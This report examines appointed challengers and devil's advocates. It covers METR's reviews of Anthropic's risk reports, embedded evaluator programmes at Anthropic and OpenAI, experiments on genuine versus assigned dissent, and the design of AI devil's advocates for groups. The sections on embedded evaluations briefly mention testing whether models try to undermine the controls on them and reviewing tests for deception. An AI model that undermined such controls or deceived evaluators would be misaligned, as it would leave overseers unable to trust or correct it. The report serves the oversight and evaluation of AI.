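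METR's reviews have had some influence. In May 2026 it published an original and an updated review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected the public report to change along the lines described in the updated review (METR, 2026).

A sharper disagreement followed Anthropic's August report. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that the company told the public AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would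 have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the date it covered. It could still correct the public account and influence later decisions, but it was too late to inform the public while the July models were new.

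Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind a companion assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

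Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

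### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which METR staff work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must be independent and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Sizov's article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

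OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

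| Arrangement | Access | Length | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact only in preset categories, and METR can criticise its choices |
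| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | 4 months | OpenAI can redact and request delays, and Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | 6 weeks | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

OpenAI's arrangement soon led to a dispute about access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not met the promise. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking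 Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

The dispute was public partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. Without that right, readers could mistake a report based on a small part of one training run for a finding that the whole company had no problems.

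### Terms of appointment

An organisation should settle the terms before the challenger sees a proposal, because any later change will look like a reply to a particular objection.

**Reporting line.** The challenger should report to the decider, or to someone senior to both the decider and the proposer. If a chief executive both proposes and decides, the challenger should report to the board. Anthropic has a body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can ask for an external review of a risk report. This power matters only if the Trust uses it, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* observes that it had not done so as of the August report.

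The proposer should have no say in the challenger's pay, promotion or next job. A two-year posting gives little protection to a challenger who must then return to the proposer's department. For an outside firm, the equivalent risk is losing the next contract.

The challenger needs a fixed budget for tests and outside advice. In the worked example in "Deciding whether an uncertainty score is enough", a test costing 2 units raised a project's expected value by 13. A proposer who could refuse to fund the test could block that gain.

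**Access.** The challenger should be able to see everything the proposer used and to speak to the staff who produced it. A written agreement should list any exceptions and name who will settle disputes. If somebody refuses a request, the challenger should record the refusal in their report.

**The right to publish.** Inside a company, it is usually enough for the decider to receive the objection in the challenger's own words, with no edits by the proposer. Where the public bears the risk, the challenger should be able to publish the objection. The company may need to protect trade secrets, but it should list the permitted grounds for redaction in advance and limit how long publication can be delayed.

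A challenger has reason to be careful about objecting if the proposer can dismiss them at any time, but may grow close to the people they criticise if they stay for many years. A fixed term of two or three years is a reasonable compromise, provided nobody can cut it short because of an unwelcome objection. A waiting period before the challenger can join the proposer's team would also help.

Control over an AI challenger's instructions, training and replacement is the nearest equivalent to control over a human challenger's pay and promotion. If the proposer can rewrite the instructions after a harsh review, the challenger isn't independent, even if it runs on a separate computer.

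These terms don't remove personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. That doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and its disagreement over the August report is some evidence that it doesn't simply defer. But an organisation that wants a check on a very large decision should appoint more than one challenger, including at least one from outside the proposer's social circle.

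### Whether everyone else stops doubting

A dedicated challenger might make other people less careful. An engineer who used to check calculations twice may leave the second check to the challenger.

A weak challenger can do more harm than having none if the team trusts it and checks its own plans less carefully. Suppose a project team catches half of the serious faults in its plans, but only 20% after a challenger is appointed. If the challenger catches 60% of the faults the team misses, together they catch 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%, which is still better than before. If the challenger catches only 20% of those faults, the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36%, and the organisation would have been safer without the appointment.

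The FDIC version of the bank guidance keeps developers responsible for testing their own models and adds an independent review afterwards. An organisation can do the same by making the proposer submit a list of the plan's main weaknesses before the challenger starts work. If the challenger finds an obvious fault that isn't on the list, this should count against the proposer. Anthropic likewise writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" after evaluators arrive, though this promise isn't evidence of how its staff behave.

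Giving nobody specific responsibility also has risks. "Building a challenger into a team of AI agents" describes an experiment in which naming one agent as safety lead improved the team's behaviour.

### What distance costs in knowledge

An independent challenger may know too little to find the important faults. In the hidden profile described earlier, only Y knew fact a5, and an outsider would not have known that it existed.

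Suppose an insider would find 60% of the faults in a plan but leave half of them unreported because of worries about promotion, so the decider would hear about 30%. An outsider who finds only 40% and reports them all is more useful. Better access might raise the outsider's share to 50%. But an outsider who could read only the proposer's summary might find 20%, and the insider would be the better choice.

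The challenger's pay, promotion and authority should be separate from those of the people who propose and decide, but information should flow between them as freely as possible. Under the FDIC version, reviewers should treat a model's developer as an important source but not rely on the developer alone. Embedded evaluators similarly work beside the people they assess but are employed by another organisation. A company that can't afford this could borrow a specialist from another department, as long as that specialist's manager has no stake in the proposal.

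A knowledgeable and independent challenger can still go unheard, as happened with the Israeli devil's advocate unit discussed in "Getting objections answered before the decision". The challenger also needs someone in authority who has to reply to its objections.

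## Choosing who should object

An organisation can choose a challenger who believes the objection (genuine dissent) or assign someone to object regardless of what they believe (contrived dissent). Genuine dissent usually does more good, but it requires someone who disagrees and is willing to say so. Contrived dissent can be arranged for any meeting.

### People who could fill the role

The easiest option is for the chair to ask one member to argue against the plan for a single meeting. That member already knows the business and can start at once. But they may have only an hour to prepare and no practice in the role, and they go back to working with the proposer the next morning.

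Rotating the job spreads this burden and keeps anyone from becoming known as the person who is against everything. Members also improve with practice. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1989 experiment in which structured debate became more effective as groups gained experience. The paper suggests that people at first find it strange, even irritating, to argue for something they don't believe.

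A standing unit has time to do its own research and can keep a record of which objections proved right. It also costs several salaries, and colleagues may stop listening if they always expect it to object. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, American intelligence agencies tried to make devil's advocacy a permanent part of their work. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the attempt as a failure, but says its lessons helped bring about later efforts such as the Red Cell, a challenge unit created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

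An outsider has no promotion to lose, but may not know enough to find the important faults.

Someone who already disagrees with the plan has found a reason to doubt it without being asked, and cares whether the others accept that reason. But that person may also have a stake in the outcome. For example, the head of a rival project may sincerely think the plan is a mistake and also want its budget.

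### Evidence for assigned objectors

Most research on assigned objectors compares two techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, which dates from a 1969 study by Mason, people debate two plans built on opposing assumptions. Fjermestad (2019) reviewed the 52 studies that followed Mason's in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the experiments mostly used students and had nobody in a leader's role, whereas the case studies involved practising managers.

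According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. But this finding is about individuals, and a group also has to gather facts from its members and reach agreement.

In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a business case and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on expert advice without built-in conflict. Groups that communicated by computer considered more solutions and were more satisfied with the process than groups that met in person, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. A company could therefore collect objections and alternatives in writing and make the final decision in a meeting.

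Unchallenged expert advice is a fairly weak baseline, because it gives a group little reason to look further. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) used a stronger one, comparing dialectical inquiry with an organised method of reaching consensus. Groups made equally effective decisions with either method. The experiment didn't include a devil's advocate, but it suggests that some of the benefit of these techniques may come from following any orderly procedure.

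Intelligence analysts have also looked for evidence, because a 2004 American law requires them to use structured techniques of this kind. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew a random sample from the research literature and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works. A third of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one agency said they never used any of the structured techniques. Analysts with training were more likely to use them, while time pressure made no significant difference. An organisation that wants its staff to act as challengers should therefore train them to do it.

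There is less evidence for whole teams of critics. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, finds that mock trials and war games give some support for red teams, which try to criticise or defeat a plan, but finds little general evidence that they improve group decisions.

### How listeners respond to a role

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues have compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. In an early study, a devil's advocate mainly led listeners to think of more support for the view they already held. The listeners didn't know what the advocate believed, so a more sincere advocate might have done better.

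*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whom listeners knew to agree with the assigned position, one whom they knew to disagree with it, and one whose own view they didn't know. The genuine dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three, including the advocate known to believe the assigned position. Giving a real dissenter the title of devil's advocate may therefore make them less effective.

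In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that the effect of information depends on who presents it, though people assume it doesn't. Nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, she said, but meeting someone who sincerely believes the opposite makes people reconsider. A group may also feel that it has done its duty to the other side once the devil's advocate has finished speaking, and then carry on as before.

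The experiment compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters, so it doesn't show that an advocate is worse than having no challenger. It also measured the solutions people thought of. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) caution that people may respond differently to a dissenting view when they read or hear it on their own than when they argue about it in a group that has to decide.

### When group members really disagree

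*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy. The study put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate.

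In the same study, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from searching mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look at evidence against it.

A more balanced search doesn't guarantee a better decision. The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured decisions directly, using a hidden profile task. Students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. Each committee member had read only part of the file, and that part made the best candidate, C, look worse than the others:

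| Candidate | What each member read | The full file |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D, each | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

The students read and memorised their material alone and wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, so they could choose how much the members disagreed without changing the facts available to them. They told every group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. For comparison, members of some other groups read the full file.

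| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| All three had read the full file | 19 | 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who was right helped most, although they could not prove the case for C from their own notes. The rise from 7% to 26% is less certain, because a difference that large would occur by chance just under one time in 20. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

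### Why a wrong dissenter helped

Groups that agreed at the start had little reason to talk. In one, the members named their favourites, saw that they matched and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates. On average, these groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54% of the available facts, compared with 26 minutes and 71% for groups that disagreed, whether or not anyone in them preferred candidate C.

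Suppose one member wants candidate A and another wants B. Each brings up the faults of the other's choice, including some that only one person knew about. Both candidates start to look worse, which gives the group a reason to consider someone else. Groups that disagreed, but in which no one wanted C, the right choice, mentioned 58% of the facts about C, compared with 46% in groups that agreed. In groups where one member wanted C, the figure was 77%. Statistically, how much each group talked about C explained almost all of the benefit of disagreement.

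Disagreement also made the discussion less one-sided. On a scale where 0.5 is even-handed, members' tendency to repeat facts that suited their own preference averaged 0.65 in groups that agreed and 0.54 in groups that disagreed. This better balance probably matters as well as the amount of discussion, because in several other experiments groups discussed more without making significantly better decisions.

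Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help in their 1985 experiment but found no benefit. They gave group members different facts to create disagreement, but only about a quarter of the groups ended up with the intended split in preferences. That may have been too little disagreement to show an effect.

The 2006 figures allow a rough estimate of how much an uncertain dissenter improves a group's choices. If a dissenter has one chance in four of being right, a group would choose correctly about 0.75 × 26% + 0.25 × 62% = 35% of the time, five times the rate for groups that agreed. The extra discussion would take three people about 11 minutes each. But the researchers designed the task so that groups that agreed always started out wrong, and a dissenter has much less to correct when a group's first choice is usually right.

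Dissent may also do more harm in a permanent team than among students who meet once. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that it can weaken a team's cohesion and lead people to withdraw from the work. They suggest this is less of a problem when members feel they belong together and see differences of opinion as a way to reach better decisions.

### Whether role-play can do the same

Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) tried to get the benefits of disagreement from groups whose members didn't need to disagree. They gave 28 groups of three students four tasks, such as choosing a flat or hiring a manager, with three options in each. Half the groups talked freely. In the others, each member argued for one option for three minutes and then switched, until everyone had argued for all three. These groups then had four minutes to decide. Switching ensured that a member who knew something bad about an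 option would not spend the whole meeting defending it.

Groups with rotating advocates mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in free discussion, and the gap was wider in the last two tasks. But their decisions were no better. Three of the tasks were hidden profiles, and the groups as a whole solved only 7% of them. When most members started with the same favourite, the group nearly always chose it. Nemeth cites a similar pattern in real juries, where the verdict matches the first-ballot majority almost 90% of the time.

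In this experiment, no group found the right answer when none of its members had preferred it at the start. Of the 46 pilot-selection groups whose members all started with wrong answers but disagreed with each other, 12 found the right one. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The advocacy experiment was also small, with a roughly even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions. Still, taking turns arguing for each option seems to bring out facts without changing people's minds.

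Combining real dissent with an assigned devil's advocate looks more promising. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two options. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The formal role may have made it easier for members who already had doubts to press them. Less escalation isn't always better, though, because a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

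### Why the studies seem to conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once each result is set beside what the researchers compared and measured.

| Work | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis | Devil's advocate or none | Individuals' judgments | Better with an advocate |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry or expert advice | Options considered and quality of the choice | Best with an advocate |
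| Nemeth and colleagues | Devil's advocate or genuine dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Better with a genuine dissenter |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002 | Devil's advocate and real disagreement | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement reduced it more |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | Rotating advocates or free discussion | Facts mentioned and quality of the choice | More facts, no clear change in choices |
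| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2008 | Devil's advocate, real disagreement, both or neither | Escalation over several decisions | Lower with both |

Devil's advocates work better than little or no challenge, but worse than people who really disagree. An assigned objector is therefore usually worth having when nobody would otherwise object, but is a poor replacement for a real dissenter who is already available.

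An organisation should expect more from an assigned challenger when everyone has the same file than when each department knows something different. Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) point out that experiments on devil's advocacy usually give every member the same information. The advocate then only has to make people think harder about what they have already read. There is much less evidence that an assigned advocate helps when only one person knows the decisive fact.

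### Look for a dissenter first

An organisation should look for someone who already disagrees, and assign someone to object only if it can't find anyone suitable. For a very large decision, it should use both a real dissenter and an assigned challenger.

The search should start before the meeting. Each person can privately write down their preferred option and the best reason they know against the proposal. Someone outside the discussion then removes the names and circulates the answers. This resembles the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, in which people give anonymous opinions and reasons over several rounds. Collins recommends it as a way to bring out doubts. A member who is afraid to speak can still raise an objection this way, although nobody can question an anonymous author face to face.

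It helps to ask people who won't be at the meeting. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their pilot-selection task in advance, 9 of 83 people who had seen only one member's share of the facts already preferred candidate C. At that rate, three people picked at random would include someone who preferred C about 29% of the time, and ten people about 68% of the time. In a real organisation, the chance rises more slowly as you ask more people if they have all heard the same presentation.

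Organizers should look for people with different opinions, which a mix of backgrounds doesn't guarantee. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of an American president's cabinet, whose members may differ in sex and race but are chosen for loyalty and similar politics. The dissenter doesn't have to be popular. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) report in *Better Than Individuals?* that dissent can improve a group's thinking even when the group doesn't value the dissenter.

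If someone does disagree with the plan, the decider should give them the relevant papers and enough time to prepare, and let them speak as themselves. A dissenter who would gain if the plan were rejected should say so. If the stakes justify a second challenger, that person can look for faults the dissenter has missed and check the dissenter's argument.

An organisation that is still choosing a committee can include people who prefer different options. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise spreading preferences widely even though this didn't improve decisions in their experiment. A lone dissenter facing a solid majority is more likely to stay silent, and a wider spread makes it more likely that somebody has the right answer. Choosing members by their preferences isn't practical for a company board, which has the same members for every decision.

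If nobody disagrees, the organisation should assign a challenger and ask for more than a few remarks at the end of the meeting. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing a case against buying it. The writer has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to genuine dissent as a group can get when everyone agrees, because people who work seriously on the case may start to see real problems. This is her judgment of one firm's practice, and she gives no figures on whether its investments improved.

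The choice of challenger should depend on the work. One member can do the job for an occasional decision of moderate size, if they have time to write a proper case. A committee that meets every month should rotate the role so that everyone gets practice. A standing unit makes sense when serious decisions come up often and the objections need research. An outsider makes sense when every insider has a stake in the same answer. An AI system can also take the role, and "Building an AI challenger for a human group" explains how to set one up.

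## Building an AI challenger for a human group

An AI system can read a long file in seconds, attend every meeting and object to a chief executive without risking a promotion. But someone has to decide what it reads, when it speaks and what it does with doubts that people share in private. Researchers have tested several designs since 2024, mostly with strangers in text chats.

### An experiment with 138 groups

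The best evidence that an AI can improve a group's decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 414 people worked online in groups of three, and each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The task was a hidden profile. Each candidate was rated on ten criteria, and the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the ratings on four criteria, and each member also saw two that nobody else did. Candidate A was the right choice, with four exceptional ratings to the others' three, but only one of A's four was visible to everyone.

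Some groups worked alone, some had an AI that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private AI assistant. The AI could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative to the group's favourite. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer, so it could only use what members said in the chat.

After each new message, the system scored the three possible interventions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help at that moment. Quick agreement without objections raised the devil's advocate score, while active disagreement or a recent intervention of the same kind lowered it. If the highest score was above 70, the AI wrote a message of that type of up to 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and scored the conversation again.

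| Help from the AI | Groups that all voted for A | Privately held facts about A mentioned (out of 6) | Members who saw a devil's advocate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 | None |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 | 56% |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 | 76% |

Either kind of help multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true benefit could be quite small or very large.

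This experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because its messages were always combined with summaries and prompts. Almost every participant with an AI saw a summary, and the summaries may account for much of the AI's effect. The AI was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. That count determined the right answer, but few real decisions have such a simple scoring rule.

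A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, and groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for somebody. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the AI helping members agree.

Finally, each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so every group had one member with a reason to prefer A. Groups with that kind of disagreement already do better, as discussed in "Choosing who should object". The experiment doesn't show whether an AI could correct a group that starts out agreeing on the wrong option, which is when a group most needs a challenger.

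### What the AI should argue against

Many groups now begin with an AI's recommendation. A challenger can object to that recommendation or to what most members think. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. In the study, 120 groups, usually of three people, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp for each defendant. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such people out of its training data.

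The devil's advocate was a separate AI that used GPT-3.5. In some groups it asked three short questions at the start and then said nothing more. In others it replied throughout the discussion whenever a member argued for the position it was supposed to challenge.

Of the four versions, only the interactive one that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points, with a p-value of 0.047. With four versions tested, one result that close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of case RiskComp had trained on. The advocate had RiskComp's predictions, but nobody had told it about the gap in the training data.

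Challenging the majority made no reliable difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the AI's arguments weren't persuasive enough, or that attacking members' own views hurt their confidence and made them less willing to talk. The study used GPT-3.5, which was much weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a newer AI would do.

People who worked with the most effective version rated their own performance the lowest of any group and also thought less of their teammates' information. An organisation that chose its AI challenger by a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the one that helped most.

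In *Beyond the Recommender*, an emerging-research paper, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) plan to compare an AI that recommends an option to a manager with one that questions the manager's assumptions. They expect the challenger to make managers think harder about the information, but also to require more mental effort. The abstract gives these hypotheses but no findings. An organisation that wants both a recommendation and a challenge should get them from separate systems with separate instructions, because a system that has just argued for an option may not challenge it strongly enough.

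### What the AI should see

An AI challenger needs the evidence behind the proposal, including evidence about where the proposal's sources are weak. In the reoffending experiment, a sentence about RiskComp's training data might have helped the advocate more than any change to how it asked questions.

An AI challenger doesn't necessarily need everyone's confidential information. Córdova and colleagues gave their group-wide AI the names of the criteria and told it which member held which ones, but withheld the ratings. The AI could then ask the right person about teaching or funding without knowing the answer. This is a practical way to deal with facts that only one member knows. A company could similarly tell its AI that the legal team has read the supplier's earlier contracts, even if the contracts themselves are confidential.

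The members have good reason to hide their preference from the AI at first, because an AI that knows what they prefer can simply argue the opposite. If the AI reviews the papers and writes down its objections before it learns their preference, the group can see whether it found those faults independently.

The AI should also have to show where each fact comes from. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) is a speaking AI that joins video meetings, reads a shared document in advance and corrects factual mistakes. The researchers split the document into numbered sentences, and the AI can speak up only if it can point to one that supports the correction. The software then retrieves the original wording of that sentence. Of the 23 people who tried it in live meetings, 21 wanted to see the source on screen.

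### When the AI should speak

The simplest rule is to object at a fixed interval. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had an AI object after every eight messages, which gave each of the four members time to speak twice. With this rule, the timing doesn't depend on what people are discussing. The scoring system with a threshold of 70 is more flexible, but nobody has yet compared it with a fixed schedule on the same task.

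AI systems that decide for themselves when to speak tend to speak too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to hold group chats and then write factual messages that would have helped. The participants marked when they would have welcomed each message. The researchers then replayed the chats to 15 AI models, which had to choose when to speak without knowing what came next. The models spoke too early for every participant in 46.4% of cases and too late for every participant in only 1.0%. People who hadn't been in the chats also spoke too early, but less often (39.7%).

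The models' written reasoning suggests why. Almost 93% of their justifications for speaking mentioned only that the message was relevant, and almost none considered waiting. When given the full transcript, the models placed 92.7% of messages at a time that at least one participant found acceptable. They could evidently recognise a good moment afterwards but struggled to wait for it. The messages were helpful facts, and objections may be even more sensitive to timing.

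Oh and colleagues designed their software, *Jarvis*, to give the group a few turns to notice when somebody gets a fact wrong. In tests on scripted discussions, it stayed silent in 97% of the cases where people corrected themselves. It could speak in the next pause or raise a virtual hand and wait for someone to call on it, and participants preferred the raised hand.

Timing is easier in a formal meeting because the chair can put the AI on the agenda. The AI should present its main objections after members have written down their own views and before anyone starts to defend a favourite. A second slot just before the vote would let it respond to what it has heard. It then has to decide when to speak only for factual corrections, and the raised hand works well for those.

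It is less clear how much disagreement people will tolerate. In Chiang and colleagues' study, group members got tired of a devil's advocate that repeated itself, and one wrote "Let the devil dance by its own". But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of 55 experts, found no sign that those who had disagreed with an AI more often became less willing to accept its advice later. Repetition may annoy people more than disagreement does. Lee and colleagues' system compared each draft with its earlier messages to avoid repeating itself.

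### Questions, counterarguments and tone

An AI challenger can state an objection, such as "This supplier has missed two of its last five deadlines", or ask a question, such as "What happens if the supplier is late?" Lee and colleagues chose gentle questions because earlier research suggested that they make people think more than direct rebuttals do. Córdova and colleagues' devil's advocate named the group's favourite option, chose a rival and gave reasons for preferring the rival. Both approaches had some success, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show which is better.

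A question is easier to answer without losing face, but it can be so general that it fits any proposal. For example, Chiang and colleagues' advocate asked whether the jury had relied only on the defendant's criminal record, a question that invites a quick "no". The AI should therefore state a checkable fault first and then ask the question that would settle it: "The supplier has missed two of its last five deadlines. What has it changed since then?"

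People's own accounts suggest that specific facts matter a great deal. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports on conversations in which an AI argued against people's belief in conspiracy theories. Among those whose belief fell, the most common explanations were that the AI had given them new evidence and argued clearly, and some mentioned its patience or politeness. Some who didn't change their minds complained that it repeated itself, missed their point or gave no sources. People explaining their own reactions may overlook other causes.

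An AI challenger that sounds certain can backfire. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were true tended to move further from an inaccurate AI's accusations of lying as the AI's confidence rose. Business objections don't usually accuse anyone of lying, but an AI that writes "management has concealed the cost" will probably provoke more resistance than one that writes "the budget on page 12 leaves out the cost of training".

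A blunt AI can still be useful. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 followed written steps for thinking about people who might object, and 15 received objections from a deliberately adversarial AI. One objection might be that older residents without smartphones couldn't use a feature. The students then revised their designs.

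| Support between drafts | Existing ideas edited | New ideas added |
|---|---|---|
| Own review | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| Written steps | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Objections from the AI | 1.93 | 1.27 |

The AI led to significantly more edits than unaided review, but not significantly more than the written steps. An organisation should therefore try a good checklist before it pays for an AI challenger. The experiment counted edits and didn't test whether the designs improved.

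Most students coped with the harsh tone, and one said they skipped over it to get to the information. Another was discouraged because they felt the AI had criticised every part of the design. Some felt more confident afterwards because their ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro consider this a risk, since an AI's guess about what residents might say is no substitute for asking them.

The students could also mark ideas that they didn't want the AI to challenge further. Eleven of the 15 did so, and some of them protected their decision to use a chatbot or other AI. This control may suit a designer working alone, but a proposer could use it to shield the weakest part of a plan, so the decider should set the limits instead.

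### One message for everyone or private messages

In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, private and group-wide messages led to equally accurate decisions but seemed to work a little differently. Groups with a shared AI mentioned more of the privately held facts about the best candidate than groups without an AI, while groups with private assistants spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

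Participants preferred the shared AI, rating it significantly higher on seven of eight questions, including how much it felt like a collaborator. Some participants with private assistants disliked that other members were getting different messages.

Another reason for a challenger to address the whole group is that everyone can then check its objection and see whether the proposer answered it. Someone who receives an objection privately may keep it to themselves. Private messages are better for asking a quiet member whether they have something to add, because a public prompt could embarrass them.

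### Passing on private doubts

An AI could also give a nervous member a way to object in secret. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would take a member's private doubts, reword them and present them as the AI's own. With an anonymous suggestion box, the group knows that someone disagrees, and in a small group it may be easy to guess who. If the AI also raises its own objections, the other members can't tell which ones came from a person.

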